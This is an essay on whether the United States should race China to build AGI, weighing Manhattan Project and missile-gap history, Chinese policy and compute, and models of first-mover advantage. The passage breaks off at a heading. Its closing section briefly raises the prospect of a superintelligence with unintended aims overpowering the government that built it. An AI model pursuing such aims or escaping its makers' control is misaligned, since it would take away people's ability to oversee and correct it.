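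Compton was right about the German scientists. They understood that a bomb was possible, but they expected it to take three or four years, and Germany needed the workers and materials for weapons it could use sooner. American fears of a German bomb peaked in about the same months that Germany stopped trying to build one. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed.

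British intelligence had worked this out by the end of 1943. It had a spy in German scientific publishing, it could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and it saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion", because nobody had explained away reports that Germany had enough raw material. The proof came from the Alsos Mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that it found "irrefutable documentary evidence" in Strasbourg in November 1944 that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as adding that this was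 eight months before the first American test.

The discovery changed very little. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were already running or close to it, and the United States could still use the bomb against Japan. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told congressional leaders in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was describing the race in the past tense, as the reason he had spent the money. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left Los Alamos at the end of the year, was the only scientist to leave because he thought his work had lost its purpose.

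Groves's caution is easy to defend, since nobody can prove that a secret program doesn't exist. But his standard of proof meant that no evidence gathered before the Allies occupied Germany could have stopped the project.

### The missile gap

The second error began with a real Soviet achievement. In August 1957, two months before Sputnik, the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear weapon to the United States. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), American officials began to worry that year that the Soviets had pulled ahead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this worry by claiming that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

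American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs grew quickly. In December 1957, according to Military Wiki, intelligence agencies expected up to ten prototypes. Eight months later they thought the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two after that. Weapons and Warfare quotes a similar forecast from November 1959 by General James Walsh, the Air Force's intelligence chief. People now often shorten these forecasts to 500 missiles by 1960, as in Minval Politika's Russian summary of a *Foreign Policy* article, but the forecast date for 500 was usually 1961 or 1962.

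| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies, August 1958 | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Air Force intelligence, November 1959 | 50 in mid-1960, 250 in mid-1961, 500 in mid-1962 |
| Intelligence agencies, early 1960 | 35 on launchers in mid-1960, 140–200 in mid-1961 |
| Intelligence agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in place |
| Daniel Ellsberg's figure for 1961 | 4 |

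The September 1961 estimate, reprinted in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, attributes the "sharp downward revision" to "new information". The estimate was still too high. Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, wrote that the Soviets had exactly four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty.

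In 1958 the analysts wrote that the Soviet Union had "the technical and industrial capability" to field all those missiles, which was probably true. They went wrong by assuming that Soviet leaders would order as many as Soviet factories could build. Ellsberg concluded that Khrushchev had deliberately passed up a crash program during the only years when it could have given him a disarming first strike. This shook Ellsberg more than the numbers did, because he had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted world conquest and would take any chance to achieve it.

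An earlier estimate, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, also discusses whether Soviet leaders might think that rapid deployment in 1961 would let them "impose their will" on the United States. After that year, better-protected American missiles would make this much harder. The argument for racing to AGI now centers on the same idea, that the leader will have a short period in which it can overpower everyone else. American analysts took that idea seriously even though the Soviet Union, the supposed leader, wasn't trying to exploit such a period.

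Secrecy prolonged the error. Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that made him doubt Khrushchev's boasts, but he wouldn't share them with his critics. In April 1960 a working group of military and intelligence officers reported that the Soviets had only one operational ICBM site. The official estimate didn't fall close to that level until September 1961. The CIA's later paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, argues that the agencies' estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The CIA had an obvious interest in saying so, but politicians and the Air Force did find the gap useful.

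### "Are you really in a race?"

Haydn Belfield, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge, uses these two episodes to warn people who worry about AI. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022) compares Szilard and Ellsberg, two intelligent and well-meaning men who supported weapons programs because they believed a totalitarian enemy was ahead. Both later regretted it. Belfield thinks their mistake brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five years. He notes that Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all looked at the cost of a bomb during the war and chose not to attempt a full program.

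Belfield expected AI researchers to face the same temptation. They might believe in an "AGI gap", decide that a rival has a real chance of getting there first, and support a crash program costing 0.4 percent of GDP. If the rival isn't racing, they will have sped up the technology they feared. He therefore wanted them to confirm that a rival crash program exists before backing one, to be wary when officials say the evidence is secret, and to remember that governments can't build such technology without them.

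Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic organization Founders Pledge, replied that this involves some hindsight bias. Nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb in 1942, and the Soviets seemed to be ahead in rockets in 1957. A decision maker has to weigh how bad each outcome would be, and Ruhl thinks the atomic scientists made the right choice given what they knew.

Belfield mostly agreed. He had already written that the scientists were arguably right to join a project meant to deter Hitler, and he replied that the decisions of 1939–1942 and 1957–1959 were both defensible. He was troubled by how little changed when better information arrived in 1944 and again in 1961. Ruhl and Belfield's later article, *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, urges officials to check claims about a rival before responding.

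Another reader objected that two cases can't show that people usually overestimate their rivals. This is correct, and people have also underestimated them. Many American officials thought the Soviets would need a decade or more to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets built one in four years. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and wasn't making a claim about how often such mistakes happen.

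Ruhl's reply is the best defense of racing under uncertainty, but it works less well for AGI than for the bomb. If Germany had turned out to have no program, Roosevelt would have wasted a lot of money and owned a weapon he could choose not to use. Someone who builds AGI quickly because of a mistaken fear may not have that choice if they can't control the system. An advocate of racing who takes that possibility seriously needs better evidence about China than Roosevelt had about Germany.

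### Does the Chinese government have a crash program?

The question "Is China racing to AGI?" has quite different answers depending on whether it means that the Chinese state has a crash program, that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, or that someone in China has enough compute to get there first.

Jacob Helberg made the broadest version of the claim when he told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence on the day the commission published its 2024 report, which is 793 pages long. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. None of them supported Helberg's claim, and Helberg didn't respond to a request for comment.

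Lovely also looked at China's 2017 plan, which Americans often cite as proof. The plan aims for China to lead the world by 2030 and for its AI industry to reach 1 trillion yuan. In 2024, commercial forecasters already expected China's AI market to be worth about that much by 2030. If Chinese officials had been planning for a technology that would transform the world economy, they would presumably have picked a larger number.

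A critic pointed out that a public document from 2017 is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately think after ChatGPT. That seems right, and it weakens the plan as evidence for either side. Lovely replied that he wasn't claiming to know that China was *not* racing, but that the commission's failure to find evidence was fairly convincing. His inference is somewhat persuasive, since the commission's job is to study China and it had every reason to publish any evidence it had.

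More recent documents suggest a focus on using AI rather than building AGI first. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to raise industrial productivity, ease the effects of an aging population and spread Chinese technical standards abroad. According to Minval Politika, it calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though it is unclear what officials would measure. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, to orient AI strongly toward applications. The Politburo did tell officials in April 2023 to take "general artificial intelligence" seriously, but the Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose systems like chatbots.

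China's AI spending is harder to interpret. In January 2025 Chinese state investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and in March officials announced a venture fund meant to attract 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI, quantum technology and other fields. Both funds are small next to American companies' spending. But Bank of America analysts estimated in mid-2025 that the Chinese government would account for up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of AI capital spending that year. That maximum would be nearly 0.3 percent of China's GDP, not far below the Manhattan Project's peak share of the American economy.

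The amount of public money China spends doesn't rule out a crash program. How China spends it is better evidence against one, because a crash program gives top priority to a single technical goal, while Chinese public money goes to many funds, cities and industries with different aims.

Beijing's chip policy also doesn't look like a sprint. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that after the United States approved H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying the chips, to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within two years and meant to be first would probably have bought every H200 it could get. Beijing's choice makes more sense if it is preparing for a long contest and doesn't want to depend on American suppliers.

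A secret program could still exist. Belfield suggested watching for top researchers who stop publishing, large clusters of chips with no obvious commercial use, and unexplained government spending. Flyorov had inferred the existence of the American bomb program from the silence of American journals. China's best-known AI companies still publish research and give away their models, as one would expect if the state had not taken over their work. Their openness is weaker evidence about military laboratories, but those laboratories would also need many chips.

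### Do Chinese companies want AGI?

Some Chinese AI companies are pursuing AGI. Semafor reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of all its departments and become a "driving force" in developing AGI. Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of a Chinese stock market listing on pursuing AGI.

If an American company's stated goal of building AGI counts as evidence that it is trying to, a Chinese company's should too. Such a goal is easy to state, and talk of AGI helps a startup attract investors and ambitious engineers, but this is also true of OpenAI and Anthropic, and few people doubt that those two companies mean it.

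Chinese companies have much less to spend on AGI. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because it is hard to make money from models that anyone can download for free. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that these constraints, together with Beijing's policies, have pushed Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* similarly describes a crowded field in which companies enter, copy each other's advances and leave for specialized markets. That doesn't look much like Los Alamos, but the Chinese government has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, and could probably merge them faster if it decided to. Given the companies' ambitions,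 a merged program would start with people who have already been working on AGI for years.

### Does China have the compute to be first?

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and makes about 50 times as much. The first ratio is smaller mostly because American chips reach Chinese users. By the end of 2027, American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute.

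China faces two main obstacles to making its own AI chips. It can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, and it can't make enough of the very fast memory the chips need. Huawei, its leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026. The rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

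Chinese companies have found ways around the shortage. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are normally meant for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. Smugglers relabeled restricted chips with a made-up brand. The largest channel is renting servers in data centers abroad, which American rules don't prohibit. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where their company had rented about 300 servers. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

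Renting machines abroad works well enough for a company training a commercial model, but it would be a strange basis for a secret national program, because Washington could pressure the owners to cut off access. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

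Pooling compute would help China less than it would help the United States. Berg and Ho estimated that merging American AI compute would give one project four or five times as much as the largest existing one. If that is still about right, the largest American developer has a fourth or a fifth of the national total. At a 16-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese compute, that is three or four times as much as all of China has, so a Chinese Manhattan Project that seized every AI chip in the country would start with less compute than that one company.

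This calculation is rough. Chip counts differ, especially in how they treat rented chips, and Anthropic's ratio of 11 to 1 is lower even though it assumes tighter export controls. But at that ratio, the largest American company would still have more than twice as much as all of China.

Advocates of racing often reply that China has other advantages. Aschenbrenner stressed electricity, and China does generate about twice as much as the United States. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, answers in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power can't replace chips. Her main argument is that cheap power lets China run less efficient chips, but China has to have the chips first. She also points out that China generates less electricity per person, but this is beside the point because a data center needs spare capacity, however many people share the rest.

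She is also skeptical about talent. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as the leading American ones, and their researchers have less compute to try out ideas. She notes that only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, so companies in both countries train on largely the same, mostly Western data.

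Chinese models are nevertheless only about half a year behind, closer than one would expect from compute alone. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months.

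Distillation can help a company stay close behind the leader, but it can't easily put one in first place, because it needs a stronger model to copy. A Chinese company that caught up completely would lose this source of progress and have to rely on its own research and its much smaller stock of chips. China is therefore unlikely to reach AGI first as long as American companies keep up their present pace, though this doesn't settle what would happen if they slowed down.

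### A new missile gap?

Ben Vagle argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (October 2026) that people who think slower American development would let China "win the AI race" misread Beijing's capabilities. He wrote it a few weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing.

The evidence on compute and distillation supports him. If American companies released stronger models less often, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so their progress would probably slow too, though nobody knows by how much. But Amodei's limit on how far democracies can slow down seems to assume that Chinese companies would continue at about the same speed.

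Even the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) accepts that China is behind, "most especially in the development of foundation models", the large general models that companies adapt for many uses. Qian thinks the disagreement is now mostly psychological. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

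But the comparison with the missile gap is imperfect. In 1958 American analysts were roughly right about what the Soviets could build but wrong about what they would choose to build. Chinese AI companies are in nearly the reverse position, because they say they want AGI but lack the chips. It's hard to predict when a government will change its aims, but a chip shortage can ease, and the United States partly controls this one. If Chinese companies could buy more H200s or rent more servers, Vagle's claim would be less true.

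The real American lead is also smaller now. The United States had about ten times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union in 1961, while China's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one measure of model intelligence when it came out in July 2026. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, who calls the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". By September K3 had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from four American companies, which suggests that a single strong release is weak evidence of who will stay ahead.

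The best argument against Vagle holds even if China isn't racing yet. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to change the balance of power among nations, and that democracies have only a limited time to shape the competition. American intelligence agencies have assessed that Beijing wants to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI was close, they could order a crash program, starting from companies already near the frontier. American analysts might not notice for months, and companies don't have to release their best models.

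This worry also has a military version. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months matters little to armed forces, which take far longer than that to put a new system into service. China could then gain an advantage by adopting slightly weaker models faster. This serious concern is a reason to improve military procurement, but an American crash program to build AGI would not address it.

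The possibility of a late Chinese sprint is harder to dismiss. It justifies close attention to China's chips, spending and researchers, and it is a good argument for export controls, because a sudden decision to race can't produce chips that China doesn't have. It is a weaker argument for starting an American program first. The United States began a large missile buildup in response to a gap that didn't exist, and the Soviet Union began its own years later.

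## Would being first bring a lasting advantage?

If whoever reached AGI first could then dominate everyone else, even a small chance of China getting there first would justify a large effort to prevent it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 description of the extreme case, a set of advantages "sufficient to enable" one actor "to achieve complete world domination". The race argument requires something slightly weaker, a decisive advantage large enough to overpower or coerce every rival.

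Reaching AGI first doesn't guarantee a lasting advantage. A country could get there first and be only slightly ahead, or be far ahead and find little use for its lead. To gain a decisive advantage, it would need a lead so large that rivals couldn't quickly catch up by copying, and it would have to use that lead to gain power over them while it lasted.

Officials' beliefs about whether being first brings a lasting advantage affect what they would do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to advise the US government after an AGI was developed. Participants who thought the first country would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

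### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one in Kazakhstan. The Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on the design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Soviet scientists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but their government wanted to start with a bomb it knew would work. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway also stresses the need for uranium, which the Soviet Union had to find in Eastern Europe and Central Asia before it could build a bomb.

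The monopoly gave the United States limited military power. The historian David Alan Rosenberg reported in 1982 that the country had nine bombs in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. None was assembled, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

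Soviet power in Eastern Europe grew during the same four years. Soviet-backed Communist parties took full control of Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, and in February 1948 they seized power in Czechoslovakia. That June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

Historians disagree about how much the bomb helped American diplomacy. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that Truman's government hoped the bomb would make Soviet leaders more manageable, especially in Eastern Europe. If so, the bomb didn't have that effect there. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about starting a war but also less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to look frightened.

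The Berlin blockade shows why the question is hard to settle. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, and many people assumed they were carrying atomic bombs, although those planes couldn't carry them. Stalin didn't attack the aircraft supplying the city, and he ended the blockade in May 1949. But the airlift was working by then, and a Western counter-blockade was hurting the Soviets. It is equally hard to say whether the bomb kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe, since nobody knows whether Stalin wanted to invade.

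Political scientists disagree about how much leverage nuclear weapons give a state. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that threats by nuclear states don't succeed more often than threats by other states. Matthew Kroenig found that in crises between two nuclear powers, the one with more warheads usually gets its way.

American nuclear superiority lasted much longer than the monopoly. In 1955 the United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200, but when Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary a year later, the United States did not intervene. An advocate of racing can answer that the United States never seriously tried to exploit its monopoly, and that superintelligence would be worth far more than 50 unassembled bombs. Both may be true, but then the case for a decisive advantage has to rest on the differences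 between AGI and the bomb.

### Who was first in space

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, hit the Moon with a probe in 1959, put the first human into orbit in 1961 and carried out the first spacewalk in 1965. The United States still landed people on the Moon first. The early Soviet lead came largely from a powerful rocket designed to carry a heavy nuclear warhead. A crewed Moon landing needed a much larger rocket, and the Soviet one failed in all four of its test flights.

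None of these achievements let either country coerce the other. Spy satellites probably did more for American security than the Moon landing. The United States recovered its first satellite photographs in August 1960, which helped dispel fears of a missile gap a year later. Sputnik had already flown over other countries without their permission, so the Soviet Union could hardly object when American satellites did the same.

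AI development has so far resembled the space race more than the race to build the atomic bomb, because it has had many milestones and different companies have reached them first. OpenAI previewed the first well-known reasoning model, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later.

### How a six-month lead could grow

The best argument that AGI is different is the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner predicts, since a better bomb doesn't help design the next one.

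Suppose the United States builds an automated AI researcher six months before China, and that until then both countries' AI improves at the same rate. If automated research goes no faster than human research, the American lead stays at the progress human researchers make in six months. If it goes ten times as fast, then in the six months before China has one too, the United States makes as much progress as human researchers would make in five years.

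| Months after the US automates AI research | Lead if research stays at its old speed | Lead if automated research is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 ordinary years | 0.5 ordinary years |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| 6 (China automates) | 0.5 | 5 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 5 |

Aschenbrenner expects roughly a tenfold speedup. Sytsma cites an estimate of three to six times, which would make the six-month lead equal to 1.5 to 3 years of progress at the ordinary pace.

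The lead stops growing once China automates its research, unless American research keeps getting faster. China stays only six months behind on the calendar, because it goes through the same stages half a year later. If progress hits a limit after five years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace, China catches up within another six months. So a speedup can make a short lead very large, but the advantage lasts only if the leader gains something permanent from it before China catches up.

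Sytsma, an economist at RAND, asks when such a lead would keep growing. His model compares a leader and a follower by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Leaving out any temporary head start, the gap in quality changes according to:

change in quality gap per year = λ × quality gap + β × gap in use

The number λ is negative if copying closes the gap and positive if better AI helps the leader build even better AI. At −0.14, copying alone halves the gap in about five years. At 0.1, the gap doubles about every seven years, and at 0.5 it doubles in less than a year and a half. The number β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it widely.

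The gap can also grow when λ is negative, because wider use produces data that improves AI, and better AI gets used more widely. In one of Sytsma's examples, the gaps in quality and use would each shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year on their own, but each also widens the other at a rate of 0.9. Since 0.9 × 0.9 is larger than 0.2 × 0.2, the gap grows as long as hardware isn't scarce.

He ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three months to two years. The two sides returned to parity in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of those cases had a positive λ. A longer head start made the gap more extreme but barely changed how often the follower caught up. If that is right, whether AI progress is self-reinforcing matters more than whether the head start is three months or two years.

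These shares are not forecasts. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62 percent of runs. A positive λ always makes the gap grow in his model, so his choice of range accounts for most of the runs in which the leader pulled away. He also assumed that AI can replace all human labor and that nobody loses control of it. Even when AI progress fed on itself, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer, which would give rivals a long time to respond.

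Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes a similar argument about growth. If AGI makes economies grow faster and faster, a country with a small initial lead could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. The article treats copying as one of the more convincing objections, because countries that are behind can adopt the leader's technology. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that people copy and spy at human speed, so they couldn't keep up with progress at 100 times the normal rate.

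That reply is good if rivals have to copy a new idea or factory. It is weaker for AI models, because stolen weights can be used immediately and a company can automate most of distillation. The leader could keep its advantage only if it also kept its models secret, which would mean giving up much of the income from selling access to them.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's argument requires only a military advantage, which could come sooner than an economic one. In *Situational Awareness* he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but it had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. By his figures, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and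 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner expects roughly a century of military progress in a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of military technology, but a lead of half a year would equal only about five years, much less than the coalition's lead over Iraq. His claim that a lead of months could be decisive relies on different examples, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces or small drones that threaten every opposing leader.

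The war is also a limited precedent. The coalition had spent years buying its weapons and training with them, then months moving its forces to the region, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that technology alone doesn't explain the low losses, because Iraqi troops also made serious mistakes that advanced weapons could exploit.

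China has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner has to argue that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. He suggests that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage weapons on land, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. A paper from OpenAI shows how soon submarines might become easier to find. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The last of the newest American submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensing would already be 50 years ahead of what planners could expect by the end of those submarines' service lives.

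The Navy would still have to turn that science into sensors and put them in the sea. An attacker would also need to find nearly every weapon at once, because a single missed submarine could destroy several cities, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack beforehand. The leading country might shift the nuclear balance without ever being confident enough to strike. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly expects AGI to bring military advantages but thinks they are easy to overstate. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also considers whether AGI would mainly spread destructive abilities to more people. If AGI did this, being first would bring less security than advocates of racing hope.

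### Is AI progress feeding on itself?

Amodei's account of faster progress since the summer is the best evidence from 2026 that AI has begun to speed up its own development. But he also wants a legal limit to stop AI from fully taking over this work, which implies that people still do part of it.

Higher spending may also be a cause, since the largest technology companies' budgets rose sharply in 2026 too. Progress would be self-sustaining only if better AI kept producing still better AI without ever larger purchases of chips, and it is hard to separate the effect of better AI from that of more spending while companies have both. Sytsma had no data from automated AI research either. He based his highest value for λ on other researchers' scenarios and his own assumptions about how much of the gain a leader could keep.

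If American companies were already compounding their lead, Chinese companies should have been falling further behind, but there was little sign of that by mid-2026.

### How far behind are Chinese and open models?

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the leading American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch measured how long Chinese companies took to match the best American scores on an index that combines many tests. 80,000 Hours later reported a gap of about half a year.

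A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives a lower figure, saying the gap has fallen from over a year to two or three months. It gives no source and doesn't explain how the gap was measured. Its main claim, which doesn't depend on the number, is that AI has no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, whereas a country either has a working atomic bomb or it doesn't.

Kimi K3 topped Arena's front-end coding ranking, which measures only whose answers people prefer on one kind of task. K3 later fell in the rankings on a broader measure. That could be an early sign that American companies are pulling away, though newer models regularly push older ones down such lists.

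In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about three months behind the best models on average. This is a smaller gap than the one for Chinese models, even though many of the strongest open models are Chinese. The difference shows how much these estimates depend on which models and dates one compares.

All of these figures describe released models, which Chinese companies can distill. A country in an intelligence explosion might keep its best model for its own researchers, and the lag could then grow without anyone outside noticing. So the figures are good evidence that Chinese companies can follow quickly when American companies sell access to their models, but weaker evidence about a lead that a country keeps secret.

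### Inventing a technology and spreading it

A lasting advantage may also depend more on how many chips a country has than on how its models rank. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim predicted in 2025 that Chinese models would catch up on tests that year, but said this would not be "strategically decisive". He compares AI systems to remote employees. If two countries had equally good systems, the one with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many of them in drug discovery, logistics and AI research.

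CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues nearly the opposite, that China only needs to gather enough chips for one company to match the best American models. It describes planners who think the first country to reach AGI will found a "hundred-year dynasty". Heim and CSIS disagree mainly about where the advantage would come from. The largest single cluster of chips would matter most if one exceptional model could defeat a rival, but a country's total number of chips would matter more if the advantage came from millions of AI workers.

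The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which many industries can adopt. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he uses historical cases to argue that countries gain economic power from these technologies by spreading them widely, and that they can do this without having invented them. In the late 19th century, Germany led in several new industries, especially chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because it spread machine tools and mass production across many industries and trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the late 20th century, Japan took the lead in important parts of electronics but didn't overtake the United States, which was better at using computers throughout its economy.

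The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) points out that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, because people also had to make other investments and find useful applications. Over a similar period, a country six months behind in AI could do better than the leader if it was better at putting AI to use.

It is less clear which country that would be. According to the Cipher Brief article, China is probably ahead at spreading AI. The article cites a ByteDance chatbot with more than 100 million daily users, over 700 million downloads of Alibaba's models, and China's 54 percent share of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. But Ding has argued that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. The download and user figures don't show whether companies produce more as a result. The robots are better evidence, though many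 factory robots use little advanced AI.

Ding's argument may also apply less well to AGI than to electricity. Businesses adopted earlier technologies slowly partly because they needed skilled people to redesign how they worked. AGI could do much of that redesigning itself, and a company might use it much like a new employee. But it couldn't instantly build power stations, replace factory equipment or persuade an army to trust it. A country that built AGI first could therefore gain quickly in software and hacking but much more slowly in manufacturing and military strength.

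### Turning an AGI lead into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" for either country. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security for Joe Biden when Biden was vice president. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or soon will. He says a country would still have to find valuable tasks that its AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and that it might sometimes fail to find them.

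He proposes five ways AGI could change the balance of power. Faster economic growth could strengthen a country in almost every area, but Sytsma's simulations suggest that even explosive growth would take years to produce overwhelming dominance. Controlling the information people see could give a country influence abroad, although other governments can block foreign services, as China already does. New military capabilities could matter sooner, especially in hacking, but most would still need equipment and trained people.

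The other two could weaken the leader. A large-scale loss of control could turn the leader's achievement into a disaster. AGI could also cause political problems at home, for instance by taking people's jobs, and the first country to use it widely would probably face them first. CNAS recommends programs to cushion the effects on society.

The report divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. The claim that being first is decisive is mainly about the third phase, when only one country has AGI. The leader may not have time to do much with its advantage if that phase lasts a few months, but Aschenbrenner's scenario becomes much more plausible if it lasts several years. The report warns that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it. CSIS expects China to hide major advances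 and thinks the United States might discover them only one or two years later. A country that didn't know it was behind could hardly respond, but to keep its lead secret, the leader would have to avoid any use of its AGI that revealed it.

CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. That advice makes sense only if a country that comes second can still catch up. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Stokes also considers riskier responses, up to military action. The first country to build AGI therefore couldn't count on several years without interference to turn it into power.

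In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest another way to prepare for coming second. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against fast-changing AI weapons, so that it could get through a period when a rival had better AI. This would be little help against a rival that could disarm the United States within weeks, but if the rival needed years to turn its AGI into weapons and factories, the United States could use that time to catch up.

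## Would the winner control what it built?

A country can turn AGI into power only if the AGI does what the country wants. A spy could copy the atomic bomb and a mistake could set it off, but the bomb had no aims of its own, so the people who held it decided whether to use it. A superintelligence might have aims its makers never intended and be better than they are at pursuing them. Safety advocates therefore argue that the first country to build AGI might not control it.

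The objection gets stronger the more powerful AGI is expected to be. If a superintelligence could disarm China's nuclear forces, as Aschenbrenner expects, it could presumably also overpower the government that built it, a point Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make in *The Manhattan Trap*. So anyone who argues that AGI brings a decisive advantage needs a better answer about control than someone who expects it only to do office work very well. Some supporters of the race acknowledge the control problem. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, argues that the "Free World" should win but grants that existential risks remain for any winner.

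### Tegmark's "suicide race"

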